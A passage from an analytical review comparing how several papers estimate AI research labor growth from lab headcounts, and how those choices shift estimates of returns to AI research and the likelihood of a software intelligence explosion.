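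Cunningham and colleagues also credit Epoch AI for their range of 2–3x a year. Whitfill and Wu are the exception, taking their headcounts from PitchBook. They plot the headcounts without stating a growth rate, but Cunningham and colleagues put it at 2–3x a year for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Source | Log points a year | Period | Whose staff | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.85 | Since November 2022 | OpenAI | Probably Epoch AI |
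| Davidson and colleagues | 0.88 | Since ChatGPT | AI labs | Epoch AI |
| Tadepalli | 0.86 | Since late 2022 | Average of the two rows above | Same as above |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.69–1.10 | 2023–2025 | Frontier labs | Epoch AI |
| Whitfill and Wu | 0.69–1.10 | 2022–2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | PitchBook |

The close match between 0.85 and 0.88 is weak evidence that either is right. Both presumably include OpenAI's counts, so an error in those counts would bias both estimates in the same direction, and averaging them would not remove it. The research teams also overlap, as Parker Whitfill is an author of three of the five papers, and Basil Halperin and Cheryl Wu are each authors of two.

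PitchBook provides the only real check on Epoch AI's counts, but a loose one. Two sources can both report growth of "2–3x" a year and still differ widely, because over three years a lab grows 8-fold at 2x a year and 27-fold at 3x. PitchBook is also a commercial database, and estimates for OpenAI from databases of this kind rose far above the press counts after 2023.

The 0.85 figure fits the dated press counts for OpenAI, which give 0.80 log points a year from February 2023 to March 2026. But OpenAI may not be typical. In a footnote, Ho and Whitfill say AI companies are "almost doubling" their staff each year, which would be a little under 0.69 log points.

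Davidson and colleagues also give a growth rate for software researchers, 110% a year, but Tadepalli points out that they inferred it from the rest of their calibration. It is the rate that makes their model fit other data, so it can't confirm a headcount, even though a rate for researchers alone would seem useful for correcting totals that include sales and support staff.

All five papers use total staff in place of research staff. The share of staff who do research has probably fallen since 2022, which would make returns calculated this way too low. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately.

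None of the five papers gives a growth rate for lab staff before 2022. Whitfill and Wu have headcounts that go back far enough to calculate one, but use them for a different purpose. Douglas and Verstyuk's occupational series covers the earlier years only for a much broader group of workers.

### How much the results depend on headcount

Tadepalli's result depends heavily on the choice of headcount series. In the table below, efficiency growth stays at 0.92 and only the growth rate of research labor changes. The OpenAI and Anthropic headcount rates come from the press counts and the stock-market filing, and the research and engineering rates come from Zeki.

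| Growth rate used for research labor | Log points a year | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year, the top of the published range | 1.10 | 0.84 |
| Anthropic's headcount since the end of 2024 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Tadepalli's baseline | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| OpenAI's headcount since February 2023 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| OpenAI's research and engineering staff since 2022 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Illustrative slower rate | 0.30 | 3.1 |
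| Research and engineering at ten companies since 2022 | 0.21 | 4.4 |

The returns cross the threshold when research labor grows 2.5x a year (a growth rate of 0.92), which is within the range for frontier labs. Two analysts relying on Epoch AI's database could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one used OpenAI's headcount growth and the other used a rate near 3x.

Tadepalli allows for uncertainty by drawing the model's six inputs at random 200,000 times. An explosion in this model requires both efficiency and the share of research tasks that AI can do to grow fast enough. Research labor growth is in the denominator of both conditions. Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion.

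In these draws, research labor growth ranges from 0.64 to 1.15. The upper end comes from a calculation by Ho and Whitfill that counts computing power as a research input. The lower end is not based on separate data. Tadepalli set it as far below the baseline as 1.15 is above it, on a log scale. The range excludes slower rates for the wider industry, although Tadepalli mentions that its research and engineering staff grow by about 23% a year. If research labor grew at 0.30 a year and the other five inputs kept their distributions, both conditions would hold in more than 99% of draws.

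Tadepalli finds that uncertainty about research labor growth accounts for 11% of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45% for efficiency growth. The 11% reflects only disagreement about how fast the labs' inputs grew, and would be much larger if the range also allowed for the labs being the wrong population to count.

### Computing power as a research input

Headcount matters much less in models that also count the computing power researchers use for experiments. Ho and Whitfill weight each input by its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes compute 59% of the total. A more careful version, which counts only research staff but includes their shares in the company, gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill settle on 67%. With OpenAI's compute spending growing 1.3 log points a year, research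 inputs grow by

$$0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85 \approx 1.15.$$

Their estimate of efficiency growth is 1.1, so the returns are about 0.96. If staff had grown 0.30 a year instead of 0.85, the returns would be 1.13. This change crosses the threshold but is much smaller than the threefold change in Tadepalli's model, because staff have only a third of the weight.

Ho and Whitfill also correct for the fact that if AI multiplied research labor while the number of chips stayed fixed, only the labor part of the inputs would grow. In a standard Cobb-Douglas production function, where more of one input can partly make up for a lack of another, this cuts the returns to a third, or 0.32. Even if OpenAI's staff hadn't grown at all, the corrected returns would be only about 0.4. With this correction, headcounts matter less than whether researchers can make progress without extra compute.

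Cunningham and colleagues use the same weighting but assume that staff and experimental compute both triple each year, so the weights don't affect the result. They estimate that efficiency also triples each year, which gives returns of 1. They calculate that AI progress would sustain itself if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents arrived is 9%.

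This conclusion would also hold if the headcount were far off. If staff account for a third of research spending and only doubled each year, the required gain would fall from 15% to between 13% and 14%. With the same spending share but no staff growth, it would be just over 10%, still above 9%. Leaving out the compute that AI agents use for research is a bigger problem. Cunningham and colleagues omit it because nobody outside the labs knows its share of spending, but they cite an OpenAI statement that internal coding had increased its share of research compute 100-fold in six months. Including this compute would raise the growth of research inputs and lower the returns.

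They also suggest avoiding headcounts altogether by taking the growth of a lab's total research spending and subtracting the growth in the prices of what it buys. No suitable price index exists, since compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't. The price correction would be large at Anthropic, where personnel expense per employee roughly doubled in a year.

### Lab staff and compute in Whitfill and Wu

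To test whether labor can replace compute, Whitfill and Wu measure how the ratio of research compute to staff changes when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The two inputs are substitutes if labs shift strongly toward compute, and complements if the ratio hardly moves, in which case extra researchers achieve little without extra chips.

The data consist of 27 yearly observations from four labs, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor depends on how the model treats experiments. When the input is the amount of research compute, the estimate is 2.58, well above the value of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. When the input is the number of experiments near the size of the lab's largest models, the estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity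 of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

Whitfill and Wu calculate the average wage at DeepMind, and at OpenAI in its early years, by dividing total staff costs by PitchBook's headcount. If a headcount is 20% too high, compute per employee and the wage both come out too low by the same proportion. Such errors make the two move together even if they are unrelated, which pulls the estimated elasticity toward 1. These errors can't easily explain why one estimate is so far above 1 and the other so far below it, so the disagreement probably comes from the choice of model.

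The compute data are even weaker. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and experiments used the rest. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate based on the number of experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

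### Growth rates from different periods

The formula for returns assumes that both growth rates cover the same period, but they rarely do. Tadepalli's efficiency growth of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight is on the falling cost of running open models between April 2024 and November 2025, which gives 1.17 a year. The other half is on three estimates that cover roughly the decade from 2012. The staff growth is all from late 2022 onward, a mismatch Tadepalli acknowledges. Cunningham and colleagues have the same problem, because their tripling of efficiency comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023, while their staff growth is from 2023 to 2025.

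The returns are higher when both growth rates cover the same period. Dividing the recent 1.17 by 0.86 gives 1.4. For the earlier period, the longer-run estimate from language models, one of three, is 0.99 a year, and OpenAI's headcount grew by 0.34 a year between March 2019 and February 2023. Dividing them gives 2.9. This shows how much the returns can change when the headcount data come from before the boom, but 2.9 is not a serious estimate, because one small company's growth over four years is a poor measure of all the research behind a decade of progress.

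Even with matched periods, an estimate of returns can be wrong if the growth of research labor has just changed. In Jones's equation, when research effort starts growing faster, efficiency growth rises in proportion only gradually. If the true returns are 2.9 and research labor growth jumps from 0.34 to 0.80 a year, efficiency growth starts at 0.99 and climbs toward 2.3. Just after the jump, an economist would divide 0.99 by 0.80 and report returns of only 1.2. OpenAI's headcount growth jumped by that much at about the end of 2022, so estimates that use only the years since then could be too low for this reason alone.

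Ho and Whitfill assume that efficiency grew at a steady rate, but add that it might have grown faster after reasoning models arrived.

### Which researchers to count

The argument for counting only lab staff is that the labs do the most important frontier work. They have the chips to test an idea on a very large model, and Ho and Whitfill note that ideas from outside may be much less useful because nobody knows whether they will work at that scale. Companies also own a growing share of the world's AI computing clusters, and universities produce a shrinking share of notable models.

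But the labs use a great deal of research they didn't pay for. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, a shortcut between the layers of a neural network that is common in language models and owes much to work in computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff leaves out the people who developed it. The number of academic researchers probably grows more slowly than the labs' staff, so including them would lower the growth of research inputs and raise the estimated returns to research.

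Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a broader measure, the number of human researchers in the field, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Tadepalli lists the resulting returns as between 1 and 4.

Ho and Whitfill also try a wide measure, counting papers on deep learning and a particular subject, such as language or vision. This gives central estimates of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, compared with the 0.96 they get from OpenAI's staff and compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites the higher estimates, giving their range as 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields, and uses them as evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion. Because those estimates use papers to measure research effort, they depend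 on how many papers each researcher writes rather than on lab headcounts.

The effect of including researchers outside the labs on the estimated returns depends on how much a lab researcher contributes compared with one outside, a ratio nobody has measured. In a hypothetical field, the number of lab researchers starts at 5,000 and grows by 0.86 log points a year, while the number of other researchers starts at 45,000 and grows by 0.20. If everyone counts equally, research labor grows by 0.27 a year, and efficiency growth of 0.92 implies returns of 3.5. If each lab researcher contributes ten times as much to frontier progress as an outsider, research labor grows by 0.55 and the returns are 1.7.

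Unlike the lab-based estimates, GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model of how AI automation would affect the economy, starts from a 2019 count of authors. It estimates a total of about 50,000 AI researchers, about five times the combined staff of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, including salespeople. If the 2019 count is Element AI's 22,400 conference authors, a figure for 2018, reaching 50,000 by 2025 would take growth of only 0.11 log points a year, an eighth of Tadepalli's baseline.

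When a model adds AI workers to human ones, the size of the human workforce matters as well as its growth rate. AI that did the work of 50,000 researchers would double a workforce of 50,000 but multiply a workforce of 2,000 by 26.

The wider population seems the better match for the estimates above, because the efficiency data also describe the whole field. The long-run estimate for language models uses 231 models from many developers, and the recent one uses publicly downloadable models. Hiring between labs is another reason to use the wider population, since it raises one lab's headcount without adding anyone to the field. A lab's own headcount would be the right denominator for its own efficiency gains, with an allowance for borrowed ideas. Those gains are mostly secret, and Cunningham and colleagues list them among the most important numbers that AI companies could publish.
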